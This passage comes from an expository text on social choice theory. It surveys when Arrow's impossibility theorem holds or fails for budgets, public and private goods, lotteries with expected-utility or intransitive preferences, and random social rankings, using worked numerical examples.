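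For sets with two elements, independence is the same as the pairwise IIA of the classic theorem. So if there are at least three alternatives and people may rank them in any way, the social ordering has a dictator, who also dictates the choices.

The council never faces such small sets, because it can always afford less than it buys, so independence no longer implies pairwise IIA.

Excluding small feasible sets does not by itself avoid the impossibility. Grether and Plott (1982), in *Nonbinary Social Choice*, assumed finitely many alternatives that people may rank in any way. They proved that the conditions still conflict when the feasible sets are all those with at least k alternatives, for any k below the total number. With 100 alternatives, for example, the conditions conflict even if the rule covers only sets of 99 or more. Their proof extends the rule to smaller sets, one size at a time.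 To find a choice from 98 alternatives, they move those 98 to the top of everyone's ranking, put one other alternative just below them, and apply the rule to the resulting 99. This method does not work for bundles of divisible goods, because someone with continuous preferences cannot move one bundle to the top without also moving the bundles close to it.

It helps more if some alternative is always available, such as keeping last year's policy. Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and John Weymark showed in 1987 that, with finitely many alternatives, a rule without a dictator then exists even if people may rank the alternatives in any way. Each person gives one point to every alternative they prefer to last year's policy and takes one point from every alternative they like less. The rule picks the alternative with the highest total and breaks ties first by the number of opponents, then by the preferences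 of particular people in a fixed order. The comparison with last year's policy does not violate independence, because that policy is in every feasible set.

No anonymous rule meets the conditions here if there are at least three alternatives besides last year's policy and every set containing that policy can be feasible. When everyone ranks last year's policy at the bottom, the rule must ignore it. Choosing among the others is then Arrow's original problem, so one person is a dictator in all such profiles.

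### Intervals of library budgets

Suppose three council members have single-peaked preferences over the library's budget, with peaks at 2, 5 and 9 million dollars. A contract requires the council to spend at least 6 million, and the council has only 8 million. The members' best feasible budgets are 6, 6 and 8 million, with a median of 6 million. This is also the feasible budget closest to 5 million, the median of the original peaks.

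With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, choosing the median satisfies the choice axiom because the rule always follows the preference of the member whose peak is 5. It picks 5 from the budgets between 0 and 12, and still picks 5 if the range shrinks to 4 to 8. The rule also satisfies independence. When the feasible budgets are those between 6 and 8, it picks 6. If the third member's peak were 12 instead of 9, that member would still prefer larger budgets within this range, and the rule would still pick 6. Choosing the feasible budget closest to the average peak violates independence. From the same range, it picks 6 when the third peak is 9, because the average is 5.33, but it picks the average, 6.33, when the third peak is 12.

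In *Generalized Condorcet-winners for single peaked and single-plateau preferences* (1984), Moulin described all rules of this kind. The feasible sets are the closed intervals, which are the compact and convex subsets of a line, and people may have any single-peaked preferences. He considered rules that always pick a single budget and whose choice varies continuously with the ends of the interval. Those that also satisfy the choice axiom, independence, the Pareto condition and anonymity are exactly the generalized median rules with n − 1 phantom voters. The result still holds if people may be indifferent among a range of favorite budgets, but not if they may also be indifferent across a range of less preferred ones.

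These rules are attractive, but they depend little on the restriction on feasible sets because, as we have already seen, they can rank all pairs of budgets.

### When a small region reveals the whole preference

With two or more public goods, IIA and the Pareto condition imply a dictator even if all preferences are Euclidean. But Le Breton and Weymark showed that the choice versions of these conditions allow anonymous rules if every feasible set is compact and has a non-empty interior. In the plane, a set has a non-empty interior if it contains a disk.

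With Euclidean preferences on a plane, indifference curves are circles around the ideal point. Lines that cross a circle at right angles all pass through its center, so a short arc of one indifference curve is enough to locate the ideal point, which determines the entire preference. Any feasible set that contains a small disk also contains such arcs, so a member who ranks its policies the same way in two profiles has the same preference in both. If every feasible set contains a small disk, two different profiles never agree on a feasible set, and every choice rule therefore satisfies independence.

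We can then easily meet the other conditions by assigning a continuous utility function to each possible preference, adding up the members' utilities, and choosing the feasible policies with the highest total. If utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal point, the rule chooses whichever feasible policy is closest to the average ideal point. For three members A, B and C with ideal points (2, 2), (6, 2) and (4, 6), this average is about (4, 3.33).

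Independence is meant to keep irrelevant information from affecting the choice, but under this rule such information still can. Suppose the feasible policies form a thin strip, with between 3.99 and 4.01 units of library services and between 3 and 4.5 units of parkland. If C's ideal point moves from (4, 6) to (4, 9), C's favorite policy in the strip still has 4.5 units of parkland, and C's ranking of the strip changes only for pairs of policies whose parkland differs by less than 0.0001 units. But the average ideal point moves to (4, 4.33), so the council chooses one more unit of parkland. The rule satisfies independence only because C's two rankings of the strip are not identical.

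Le Breton and Weymark obtained the same result for monotonic preferences with analytic utility functions. For example, suppose someone has the Cobb–Douglas utility function LᵃP¹⁻ᵃ, where L is library services, P is parkland and a is a number between 0 and 1. At the bundle (L, P), they would give up (a/(1 − a)) × (P/L) units of parkland for each additional unit of library services. Their ranking of bundles near (3, 3) determines this rate, which determines a and therefore how they rank all other bundles. More generally, if two monotonic analytic utility functions rank bundles alike in some small region, they rank them alike everywhere, provided that neither has a critical point (a point where the rate of change of utility is zero in every direction).

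This class of preferences includes many that economists use in practice, and it can approximate any continuous, monotonic and convex preference as closely as we like. But every analytic preference also has non-analytic ones arbitrarily close to it, and no finite number of choices could show which kind a person has. It seems odd for the strength of the independence condition to depend on this difference. The possibility result is therefore largely formal, although adding up utilities is a respectable way to make decisions. The conditions also provide no basis for choosing which utility function should represent each preference.

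### Dividing a stock of private goods

Bailey (1979), in *The Possibility of Rational Social Choice in an Economy*, questioned whether Arrow's theorem applied to economic problems, because the feasible sets in an economy are infinite and Arrow's proof uses pairs of alternatives. He proposed a rule for exchange economies intended to meet all of Arrow's conditions. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, call his example problematic, but Donaldson and Weymark (1988), in *Social choice in economic environments*, vindicated his conclusion with a different example. In it, everyone receives an equal share of the stock and trades in a competitive market.

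In this setting, each feasible set consists of all the ways to divide a given stock of two or more goods, including ways that throw some away. Different stocks give different sets. People are selfish, and their preferences are continuous, strictly monotonic and convex. For the argument to work, they must also prefer any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one of the goods.

Suppose Ann and Bob divide 10 loaves and 10 glasses of wine, and each starts with 5 of both. Ann likes to spend 60% of her wealth on bread, and Bob likes to spend 40% of his. At a price of one glass per loaf, Ann buys a loaf from Bob, so she ends up with 6 loaves and 4 glasses, and he has 4 loaves and 6 glasses. If they swapped tastes, they would swap bundles. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle.

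This rule satisfies independence because only preferences close to the final bundles matter. If Ann could afford something she preferred to (6, 4), then by convexity and monotonicity she would also prefer any mixture of it with (6, 4). A mixture close enough to (6, 4) is feasible, so her preferences over feasible allocations determine whether (6, 4) is the best she can afford. Without the additional assumption, Ann might buy all the bread, and anything better that she could afford might require more bread than there is.

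The choice axiom holds trivially. An efficient division uses up the whole stock, so no division chosen from a larger stock is feasible with a smaller one, and the axiom never applies. The remaining conditions are weak enough that a rule accepting every efficient division, including the one that gives everything to Ann, also satisfies them. Equal shares followed by trade is an attractive rule because it is fair, but Arrow's conditions do not single it out.

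### Public goods that a town can produce

When a town produces public goods, one feasible set can contain another and share part of its frontier, so the choice axiom matters again. Donaldson and Weymark studied this case, as did Duggan (1996) in *Arrow's theorem in public good environments with convex technologies*. In the table, all feasible sets are compact and allow free disposal, so the town can always provide less. All preferences are continuous and strictly monotonic, and all rules satisfy the choice axiom and the Pareto condition.

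| Source | Public goods | Feasible sets | Preferences | Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaldson and Weymark | Two or more | Any family of sets with non-empty interior | Convex | Standard | A rule without a dictator exists |
| Donaldson and Weymark | Two or more | All sets, convex or not | Convex | Efficient bundles only | Dictator |
| Donaldson and Weymark | Two | All convex sets | Strictly convex | Efficient bundles only | An anonymous rule exists |
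| Duggan | Three or more | All convex sets | Strictly convex | Efficient bundles only | Dictator |

The possibility result in the top row uses a rule that fixes some profile in advance. If people's actual preferences match this profile for all bundles close enough to (0, 0), the council follows the first member's preference, and otherwise it follows the second member's. The rule satisfies independence because every feasible set contains all bundles close enough to (0, 0), so preferences within the set always determine whose preference the council follows. It satisfies the choice axiom because the council follows the same person for every feasible set.

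The rule has no dictator, since different people decide in different profiles, but in each profile one person decides everything. Which person decides depends on how people rank tiny quantities, such as a single bookshelf and a flower bed, which the council would never choose when it could afford more. This rule is hardly better than a dictatorship. Bossert and Weymark noted that nobody knew whether an anonymous rule could meet the same conditions.

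Donaldson and Weymark responded by strengthening independence so that only preferences among efficient bundles count. A feasible bundle is efficient if no other feasible bundle is better for someone and worse for no one. If two profiles have the same efficient bundles in a feasible set, and everyone ranks these bundles the same way in both, the rule must make the same choice from that set.

Arrow's proof works again under this condition. Take the bundles (1, 4) and (4, 1), and let the feasible set be the L-shaped set of all bundles with no more of either good than one of these two. Everyone wants more of both goods, so only (1, 4) and (4, 1) can be efficient, and choosing from the L is like choosing from a set with two elements. Similarly, three such bundles give a staircase-shaped set that replaces a set with three elements. The choices reveal a social ordering that satisfies IIA and the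 Pareto condition, so by the theorem of Kalai and colleagues it has a dictator.

The L-shaped set is not convex, because it leaves out (2.5, 2.5), the midpoint of (1, 4) and (4, 1). If there are two goods and every feasible set is convex, the council can again choose a median. Suppose the council has 10 million dollars and a unit of either good costs a million. Three members' favorite bundles are (2, 8), (5, 5) and (9, 1). Each member's preference is single-peaked along the frontier, so the council can choose the median favorite, (5, 5).

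Now suppose the town can have at most 6 units of parkland. The first member's favorite becomes (4, 6), and the median is still (5, 5). In general, if the set shrinks and (5, 5) stays feasible, no favorite moves from one side of (5, 5) to the other, so the rule satisfies the choice axiom. To see why, let y be a feasible bundle with more library services than (5, 5). Because the original set is convex, the segment from (2, 8) to y passes through or below (5, 5). The first member prefers (2, 8) to y, so by strict convexity they prefer any mixture of the two to y, and therefore also prefer (5, 5) to y. Donaldson and Weymark choose the favorite with the most library services, and the same reasoning works for their rule. Convex feasible sets thus make possible a rule as good as the median rule on a line.

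### Three public goods

If the council also funds sports fields, the bundles that cost exactly 10 million form a triangle instead of a line. People's favorite bundles can be anywhere in the triangle, so they no longer have a natural order with a median.

Duggan proved the first theorem for such cases that uses the standard independence condition. The alternatives form a convex set with at least two dimensions, and every compact, convex subset can be feasible. People may have any continuous, strictly convex preference with an ideal point. Under these assumptions, any rule that satisfies the choice axiom, independence and the Pareto condition has a dictator. Duggan's proof replaces Arrow's comparison of x and y with the choice from the segment between them when each person's favorite point on the segment is x or y. It also replaces sets of three alternatives with filled triangles.

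To apply this to public goods, he considered feasible sets with a flat frontier, such as all bundles that cost at most 10 million. Only bundles on the frontier can be efficient, so under the stronger independence condition only preferences on the frontier matter, and by his theorem there is a dictator on each frontier. Two flat frontiers that cross share a segment, so they have the same dictator. Any two that do not cross also have the same dictator, because a third flat frontier crosses both.

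This leaves convex sets with curved frontiers. The dictator's favorite bundle in such a set lies on a flat frontier that has the whole set on or below it and everything the dictator likes better above it. The bundle is therefore also the dictator's favorite in the larger set below the flat frontier, and the rule chooses it there. By the choice axiom, the rule also chooses it from the original set.

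Duggan's first theorem relies on line segments. These have no interior in the plane, so the theorem does not contradict the anonymous rules for Euclidean preferences. Such sets arise in practice, for example when a council must spend an entire grant on two goods. Bossert and Weymark wrote in 2006 that little was known about where the boundary between possibility and impossibility lies for choice rules.

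Duggan interpreted his result for public goods as a sign of the "undue restrictiveness" of the stronger independence condition. In 1997, Le Breton gave an example of what that condition excludes. Suppose three council members share a budget of 30 million, and each names the bundle they would buy with 10 million. A fair rule might guarantee every member something at least as good as the bundle they named. This is always possible because the council can buy all three bundles, which together contain at least as much of every good as each bundle alone. But all efficient bundles cost the full 30 million, so the stronger condition prevents the council from considering how members rank the bundles that cost 10 million.

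## Lotteries with expected-utility preferences

A town with room for only one new building, say a pool, a theater or a museum, cannot build half of one and half of another, but it can choose by lottery. A lottery assigns each building a probability. The lotteries over the three buildings form a filled triangle, which is convex, although the set of three buildings is not.

Economists usually assume that people have expected-utility preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s. Ann, for example, assigns a utility to each building and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of these utilities. Her indifference curves in the triangle are parallel straight lines, so her preference is continuous and convex in both senses.

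### Strength of preference

Ann's preference over lotteries contains more information than her ranking of the buildings. Suppose she ranks the pool first, the theater second, and the museum third, and we set her utility for the pool to 1 and for the museum to 0. If she is indifferent between the theater and a lottery with a 90% chance of the pool and a 10% chance of the museum, her utility for the theater is 0.9. If the lottery instead has a 10% chance of the pool and a 90% chance of the museum, her utility for the theater is 0.1. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, because multiplying all her utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves her preference unchanged. Neither change affects the theater's relative position between the other two.

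This information might seem to resolve Condorcet's cycle. In the table below, majorities prefer the pool to the theater, the theater to the museum, and the museum to the pool.

| | Pool | Theater | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Carol | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Adding up the utilities favors the theater, which Ann likes almost as much as her favorite. (Whether the numbers really measure how much she likes it is debatable, since she might accept only a small risk because she dislikes risk. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, recounts that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this inference in 1957.)

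However, ranking by these totals violates IIA. If Ann's utility for the theater falls to 0.1 and Carol's for the pool rises to 0.9, the pool's total is 1.9 and the theater's is 1.1. Society's ranking of the two reverses, although Ann and Carol still prefer the pool and Bob still prefers the theater.

Ann's ranking of two buildings determines how she ranks all lotteries between them, so those lotteries don't show how strongly she prefers one building to the other. She can express how strongly she prefers the pool to the theater only by comparing both with a third building, and IIA prevents society from using that comparison when it ranks the two.

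### Samuelson's conjecture

In 1967 Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem would still hold if individuals and society expressed their preferences through von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Brandl and Brandt point out that this follows directly from the original theorem for the buildings themselves, because people may rank the buildings in any way.

A dictator over the buildings might still have to share power over society's choice among lotteries. Whether this is so depends on how strong the IIA condition is.

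Some economists would rather give up IIA. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it an unfortunate idea and blames its adoption on an unreflective use of logical positivism in welfare economics.

### Independence for every pair of lotteries

In his 1986 thesis, Michel Le Breton applied IIA to every pair of lotteries. He showed that expected-utility preferences over three or more alternatives form a saturating domain, so the theorem of Kalai and colleagues implies that there is a dictator over all lotteries. Le Breton and Weymark outline the proof.

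Three lotteries form a free triple exactly when they do not lie on one line. Consider these three:

- x gives the pool and the theater a 50% chance each.
- y gives the theater and the museum a 50% chance each.
- z gives the pool and the museum a 50% chance each.

Ann attaches utilities of 3 to x, 1 to y and 2 to z if her utilities are 4 for the pool, 2 for the theater and 0 for the museum. In general, we can give x, y and z any utilities X, Y and Z by setting the pool's utility to X + Z − Y, the theater's to X + Y − Z and the museum's to Y + Z − X. All 13 rankings are therefore possible. The same method works for any three lotteries that are not on one line, because any utilities we choose for them determine a flat surface over the triangle. As we saw, three lotteries on one line cannot be ranked in all 13 ways.

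To link a pair of lotteries {x, y} to another pair {u, v}, first choose a lottery w that is different from u and not on the line through x and y. Then choose a lottery z that is not on any of the lines yw, wu and uv. Such a z always exists because three lines cannot cover a triangle. The triples {x, y, w}, {y, w, z}, {w, z, u} and {z, u, v} are free, and each shares two lotteries with the next, so they all have the same dictator. Everyone can rank any two lotteries either way, so there are no leftover pairs like those that complicated the proofs for goods.

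With only two buildings, the triangle becomes a line segment and there are no free triples. Majority voting then satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition, because everyone who prefers the pool prefers the lottery that gives it a higher chance.

Applying IIA to every pair of lotteries is a strong requirement, because a town that can toss a coin between the pool and the museum can usually choose other odds too. Brandl and Brandt therefore apply it only to sets consisting of all lotteries over some of the alternatives.

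### Independence for whole sets of lotteries

Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved Samuelson's conjecture under a weaker condition of this kind. Society's preference over lotteries on a given set of buildings may depend on people's preferences over all those lotteries, so with a set of three buildings society can take account of how strongly people feel. The Pareto condition applies only to the buildings themselves, but society must have an expected-utility preference. If there are at least four buildings, society must copy one person's entire preference over lotteries.

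Their proof used an additional continuity axiom, and they wrote that the result was false without it. According to Brandl and Brandt, however, Hylland showed in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980) that the axiom is unnecessary. The following argument uses Arrow's theorem instead of the axiom.

Let the fourth building be a skating rink, and let Ann be the dictator over the buildings. Suppose she likes the pool best and the museum least. We scale both her utility and society's so that the pool gets 1 and the museum gets 0. By IIA, the theater's utility for society depends only on people's preferences over lotteries on the pool, the theater and the museum, and the rink's depends only on their preferences over lotteries on the pool, the rink and the museum.

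Ann's ranking of the theater and the rink prevails whatever the others want. If her utility for the theater is 0.5, the theater's social utility must be higher than the rink's when her utility for the rink is 0.49, and lower when it is 0.51. Other people's preferences can therefore affect social utility only where it jumps as Ann's utility rises, and an increasing function has at most countably many jumps. At every other value x of Ann's utility, a building's social utility is F(x), where F is an increasing function.

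IIA also applies to lotteries on the theater, the rink and the museum. If Ann's utilities for the theater and the rink are x and y, with x below y, her preference over these lotteries depends only on the ratio x/y. So F(x)/F(y) can depend only on x/y, which makes F(x) a constant times a power of x. The same reasoning for the pool, the rink and the theater makes 1 − F(x) a constant times a power of 1 − x. The only function that satisfies both conditions is F(x) = x. This function has no jumps, so other people's preferences never affect society's preference over lotteries, which is the same as Ann's.

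For example, suppose society squares Ann's utilities, which are 1 for the pool, 0.75 for the rink, 0.5 for the theater and 0 for the museum. Society's utilities are then 1, 0.5625, 0.25 and 0, so it prefers a lottery with a 45% chance of the pool and a 55% chance of the theater (with a utility of about 0.59) to the rink. Now suppose Ann likes the museum much less, so that when her utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rink has 0.9 and the theater 0.8. The rink is still halfway between the theater and the pool, so her preferences over lotteries on these three have not changed. But society's utilities are now 0.81 for the rink and 0.64 for the theater, so it prefers the rink to the lottery, whose utility is only about 0.80. This violates even the weak version of IIA.

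The theorem fails with three buildings. As Brandl and Brandt note, every smaller set then contains at most two buildings, so IIA restricts only society's ranking of the buildings. Society could rank them as Ann does but let Bob and Carol decide how close its utility for the middle building is to its utility for the best. Ann would then dictate society's ranking of the buildings, but not its ranking of lotteries over them.

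If society copies Ann's preference, it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever she is, even if everyone else prefers the same one. This violates strong Pareto, which requires society to prefer x to y if somebody does and nobody prefers y. With four or more alternatives, copying one person's preference is the only rule that meets the other requirements, so no rule satisfies them and strong Pareto together. Using Bob's preference to break Ann's ties would not help, because society's preference would then not be continuous, as we saw with private goods.

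### Utilities that cannot be compared between people

In 1970, Amartya Sen studied rules that take utility functions instead of preferences as inputs. IIA then requires society's ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utilities for x and y. Adding up utilities satisfies this condition, since the totals for x and y do not involve any other alternative.

But adding up utilities requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and choices between lotteries provide no common unit for doing so. Sen therefore required that the social ranking stay the same if we multiply any one person's utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. He proved that Arrow's theorem holds again under this condition.

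Suppose Ann's utilities for x and y are 10 and 4 in one profile and 1 and 0.9 in another. Dividing the first pair by 60 and adding 5/6 gives the second pair. By Sen's condition, this rescaling does not affect the social ranking, and by IIA, Ann's utilities for other alternatives do not affect how society ranks x and y. So this change in Ann's utilities cannot change how society ranks x and y, even though the difference between them falls from 6 to 0.1. The same argument applies to everyone else, so the social ranking of x and y depends only on the direction of each person's preference between them.

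Sen assumed that people could have any utility function. But if the alternatives are lotteries, expected utility excludes many utility functions, because the utility of an even chance of x or y must be the average of the utilities of x and y. Mongin used strong Pareto to prove that the theorem still holds for expected utilities over three or more buildings.

The first part of Mongin's proof shows that society's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities people attach to them, whichever lotteries they are. If x and x′ have the same utility for every person, society is indifferent between them by the Pareto condition, so x′ can replace x in a comparison with y. This argument needs a profile that gives x, y and x′ the required utilities, which exists if the three lotteries do not lie on one line. When they do, Mongin replaces x with x′ in several steps that pass through a lottery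 off the line.

Next, Mongin shows that each person has a fixed weight, positive or zero, such that society prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher weighted sum of utilities. Sen's condition then leaves only one person with a positive weight, and that person is the dictator. Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bob both have a weight of 1. Lottery x gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob 0, while y gives Ann 0 and Bob 2, so society prefers x. If we double Bob's utilities, the sums become 3 and 4, and society prefers y, but under Sen's condition the doubling must not change the social ranking.

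Mongin notes two ways to avoid this result. One is to allow rescaling only if it multiplies everyone's utilities by the same number, so that differences in utility can be compared between people. The other is to drop Sen's condition and require society's preference to satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, society prefers x to y exactly when it prefers any lottery between x and z to the same lottery between y and z. Schmeidler and Kalai also required society to have an expected-utility preference, but their rules take preferences rather than utility numbers as inputs. John Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities also relies on expected utility for society.

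| Theorem | IIA applies to | Pareto condition | Social preference | Alternatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Breton | Every pair of lotteries | Weak, for all lotteries | Any ordering | 3 |
| Sen | Every pair of alternatives | Weak | Any ordering | 3 |
| Mongin | Every pair of lotteries | Strong, for all lotteries | Any ordering | 3 |
| Schmeidler and Kalai, Hylland | All lotteries over a given set of alternatives | Weak, for the alternatives only | Expected utility | 4 |

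*An impossibility theorem with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1997) uses the Pareto condition but replaces IIA with an analogue of Maskin monotonicity. In its usual form, Maskin monotonicity requires that an alternative society chooses remain chosen after preferences change, provided it does not fall relative to any other alternative in anyone's ranking.

### Sorting alternatives into good and bad

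An attractive rule exists if everyone sorts the alternatives into just two classes. Suppose a committee is picking a meeting date and members care only about whether they can attend. Each member then has a utility of 1 for the dates they can attend and 0 for the others. A member can rank three dates in only seven ways, including a three-way tie, and there are no free triples.

Society can add up these utilities. For a single date, the sum is the number of people who can attend. This is approval voting, in which people vote for as many alternatives as they like. For a lottery, the sum is the expected number of people who can attend.

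The approval ranking is the same as the majority ranking. When the committee votes between Monday and Tuesday, those who can attend on both days or on neither abstain, so the margin for Monday is the number who can attend on Monday minus the number who can attend on Tuesday. Majority preferences are transitive because every margin is the difference between two days' counts.

Here the rule satisfies the weak version of IIA even though it adds utilities. Unless a member is indifferent between Monday and Tuesday, their preference over lotteries on those days shows which one they consider good and which bad. An indifferent member adds the same amount to every lottery over the two days, so it does not matter whether they consider both good or both bad. The same is true for larger sets of dates. Brandl and Brandt note that any fixed positive weights for the members would also work, and approval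 voting is the version with equal weights.

Ranking lotteries by expected attendance still violates IIA. Compare Monday for certain with an even chance of Tuesday or Wednesday. If Ann can attend only on Monday and Bob only on Tuesday, expected attendance is 1 for Monday and 0.5 for the lottery. If Ann can attend on Monday and Tuesday and Bob on Tuesday and Wednesday, it is 1 for Monday and 1.5 for the lottery. In both cases Ann prefers Monday and Bob prefers the lottery, but society prefers Monday in the first case and the lottery in the second.

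### Random social rankings

Society can use chance in the aggregation rule instead of in the alternatives. In 1978 Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein studied rules that assign to each profile a probability for every possible social ranking. In their version of Arrow's conditions, society ranks a above b with certainty if everyone prefers a to b, and the probability that it ranks a above b depends only on how people rank those two. For simplicity, we assume that neither people nor society is ever indifferent between two alternatives.

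A group's power over a pair of alternatives a and b is the probability that society ranks a above b when the group's members, and no one else, prefer a to b. The first half of Arrow's proof still works with probabilities and shows that a group has the same power over every pair.

Two groups together cannot have more power than the sum of their separate powers. Suppose Ann ranks three alternatives a, c, b, Bob ranks them b, a, c and Carol ranks them c, b, a. Only Ann prefers a to b, only Bob prefers b to c, and only those two prefer a to c. Whenever society ranks a above c, it must rank a above b or b above c. So Ann and Bob's joint power, the probability that society ranks a above c, is at most Ann's power plus Bob's.

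The joint power of a group can be smaller than the sum of its members' powers. With three alternatives, society could pick two rankings that agree with all unanimous preferences and disagree about every other pair, and toss a coin to choose between them. For Condorcet's profile, the two rankings might be A, B, C and C, B, A. Ann and Bob then each have a power of 1/2, and their joint power is also 1/2. Two such rankings exist for every profile if there are at most five alternatives.

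In 1980 Andrew McLennan showed that power is additive if there are six or more alternatives. The argument uses three pairs of alternatives, A and A′, B and B′, C and C′. Everyone prefers A′ to B and C, B′ to A and C, and C′ to A and B. Ann alone prefers A to A′, Bob alone prefers B to B′, and Carol alone prefers C to C′. If society ranked A above A′ and B above B′, its ranking would contain the cycle A, A′, B, B′, A. At most one of the three people can therefore get their way, so their powers add up to at most 1. They also add up to at least 1, because Ann and Bob's joint power is 1 minus Carol's and cannot exceed the sum of their separate powers. The same argument works with groups in place of Ann, Bob and Carol.

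Each person's power is then a fixed probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Society ranks any two alternatives as if it had drawn one person at random and adopted that person's preference. If everyone has the same chance, this random dictatorship treats people equally, but it never chooses a compromise that is no one's first choice. Suppose Ann's utilities for the pool, the theater and the museum are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.9 and 1. A random dictator would choose the pool or the museum with equal probability, giving each of them an expected utility of 0.5, although both would prefer the theater, which gives them 0.9.

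## Lotteries with intransitive preferences: which preferences can be aggregated fairly

The theorems about lotteries in the last section all require society's preference to be transitive. In his 1951 book, Arrow hinted that this requirement might be too strong. He wrote that people who can choose between two alternatives can also choose any lottery between them, and that a broader concept of rationality that allowed for this might resolve the paradox. Brandl and Brandt pursue this idea by letting both individual and social preferences over lotteries be intransitive. They find that a rule can then treat everyone alike, but only if people compare lotteries in one particular way.

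### Best lotteries without transitivity

Suppose Dora prefers the pool to the theater, the theater to the museum, and the museum to the pool. To compare two lotteries, she imagines drawing a building from each and prefers the lottery more likely to give the building she likes better. No single building is best for her, because for each one she prefers another. But the lottery that gives each building a chance of 1/3 is best. Compared with any single building, it gives a better one a third of the time, a worse one a third of the time, and the same one otherwise, so she prefers no other lottery to it.

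This is an instance of Sonnenschein's theorem that continuous and convex preferences have best elements in compact, convex sets.

The theorem has a short proof. For each lottery y in the feasible set, let N(y) be the set of feasible lotteries that y does not beat. A lottery is best if it belongs to N(y) for every y. By continuity, each N(y) contains its boundary. If x is a mixture of finitely many feasible lotteries, at least one of them does not beat x, because if they all did, then by convexity x would beat itself. A 1929 theorem by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz shows that, given these two properties, any finite number of the sets N(y) have a point in common. Since the feasible set is compact, all of them together have one too.

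The proof does not require transitivity because it never compares three lotteries in a chain. It does require the feasible set to contain mixtures, so it does not apply to Dora's choice among the three buildings alone.

### Consistent choices

A best element in each set would be of little use if choices from different sets had nothing to do with each other. Brandl and Brandt therefore consider two requirements for choices from compact, convex sets:

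- Contraction: if a rule chooses an alternative from some set, it also chooses it from every smaller set that still contains it.
- Expansion: if a rule chooses the same alternative from two sets, it also chooses it from the set of all mixtures of their members.

Choosing the best elements according to a continuous and convex preference satisfies both contraction and expansion. Contraction holds because removing alternatives cannot create one that beats a chosen alternative x. For expansion, suppose x is at least as good as everything in both sets. The alternatives that are no better than x form a convex set, so x is also at least as good as every mixture of elements from the two sets.

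Conversely, if a rule varies continuously with the feasible set, always chooses either one end of a line segment or all of it, and satisfies contraction and expansion, then it chooses the best elements of some continuous and convex preference. Amartya Sen proved a similar result in 1971 for rules that choose from finite sets, but there the preference must have no cycles.

Arrow's choice axiom is stronger than contraction. If the feasible set shrinks and some chosen alternatives remain, it requires the rule to choose exactly those. Dora violates it. From all lotteries over the three buildings, she chooses only the one with equal chances. If only mixtures of this lottery and the pool are feasible, she finds them all equally good and chooses them all. This satisfies contraction, because she still chooses the lottery with equal chances, but Arrow's axiom requires her to choose only that lottery.

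Dora's choices still depend on the path, and Arrow demanded transitivity to prevent this. If she first chooses among the lotteries over the pool and the theater, she takes the pool. If she then chooses among the lotteries over the pool and the museum, she takes the museum. Had she considered all lotteries at once, she would have taken the one with equal chances. Contraction and expansion do not rule out this path dependence, so the case against requiring transitivity is weaker here than it is for Arrow's concern about best elements.

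Some economic theory also works without transitivity. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) studies how to assign objects to the same number of people by lottery. Each person gets an equal budget of play money and buys chances of receiving the objects. If preferences are continuous and convex, there are always prices at which demand equals supply. In the resulting assignment, nobody prefers another person's lottery to their own, and no other assignment is better for everyone, but one may be better for some people and no worse for the rest. In one example, the best lottery for one of three people ties with every other lottery, as Dora's does. This person would not mind swapping it for an object that the other two like least, and both of them would gain.

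### Vetoes in finite sets

Without mixtures, giving up transitivity helps much less. We have seen that if only strict social preference must be transitive, there is an oligarchy. A weaker requirement is that society's strict preferences contain no cycle, which is equivalent to every non-empty finite set having a best element. Even then, some people get a special power if there are at least as many alternatives as people.

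In the earlier example, ten people rank ten alternatives in the same circular order, each starting at a different point, so each alternative loses to a neighboring one by nine votes to one. If society sided with the nine every time, its preferences would form a cycle. So on at least one pair, a single person can stop society from adopting a preference that everyone else shares. Sen concluded in 1995 that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another even when transitivity is dropped".

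One way to share this power equally is to give everyone a veto over every social preference. Society then prefers p to q only if somebody does and nobody prefers q to p. This rule is anonymous and satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition, but it makes society indifferent whenever two people have opposite preferences. The rule violates convexity. In the earlier example, Ann's utilities for the pool, the theater and the museum were 1, 0.9 and 0, and Bob's were 0, 0.9 and 1, so both preferred the theater to an even chance of the other two. They disagree about the theater and the pool, and about the theater and the museum, so society is indifferent in both cases. If its preference were convex, it would also be indifferent between the theater and the even chance, which violates the Pareto condition.

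### The money pump

A well-known argument for transitivity is that a person with cyclic preferences is easy to exploit. Suppose Dora has the museum and pays a trader a cent to swap it for the theater, which she prefers. She then pays a cent to swap the theater for the pool, and another to swap the pool for the museum. She has the museum again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades.

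Fishburn objected that this argument uses money, which people rank transitively, to judge preferences that are not transitive. Brandl and Brandt add that the trader offers Dora only two buildings at a time. If she could choose from all lotteries over the three, she would take the one that gives each building an equal chance and would have no reason to pay for anything else.

This reply works only if the lotteries are available, and a trader who controls Dora's options may never offer them. Even if she gets her best lottery, it only ties with the pool, so she might swap it for the pool if the trader charges nothing, and the pump could start from there. The argument therefore still has some force against an individual who trades one step at a time, but less against a town that decides once with every lottery available.

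### SSB utility

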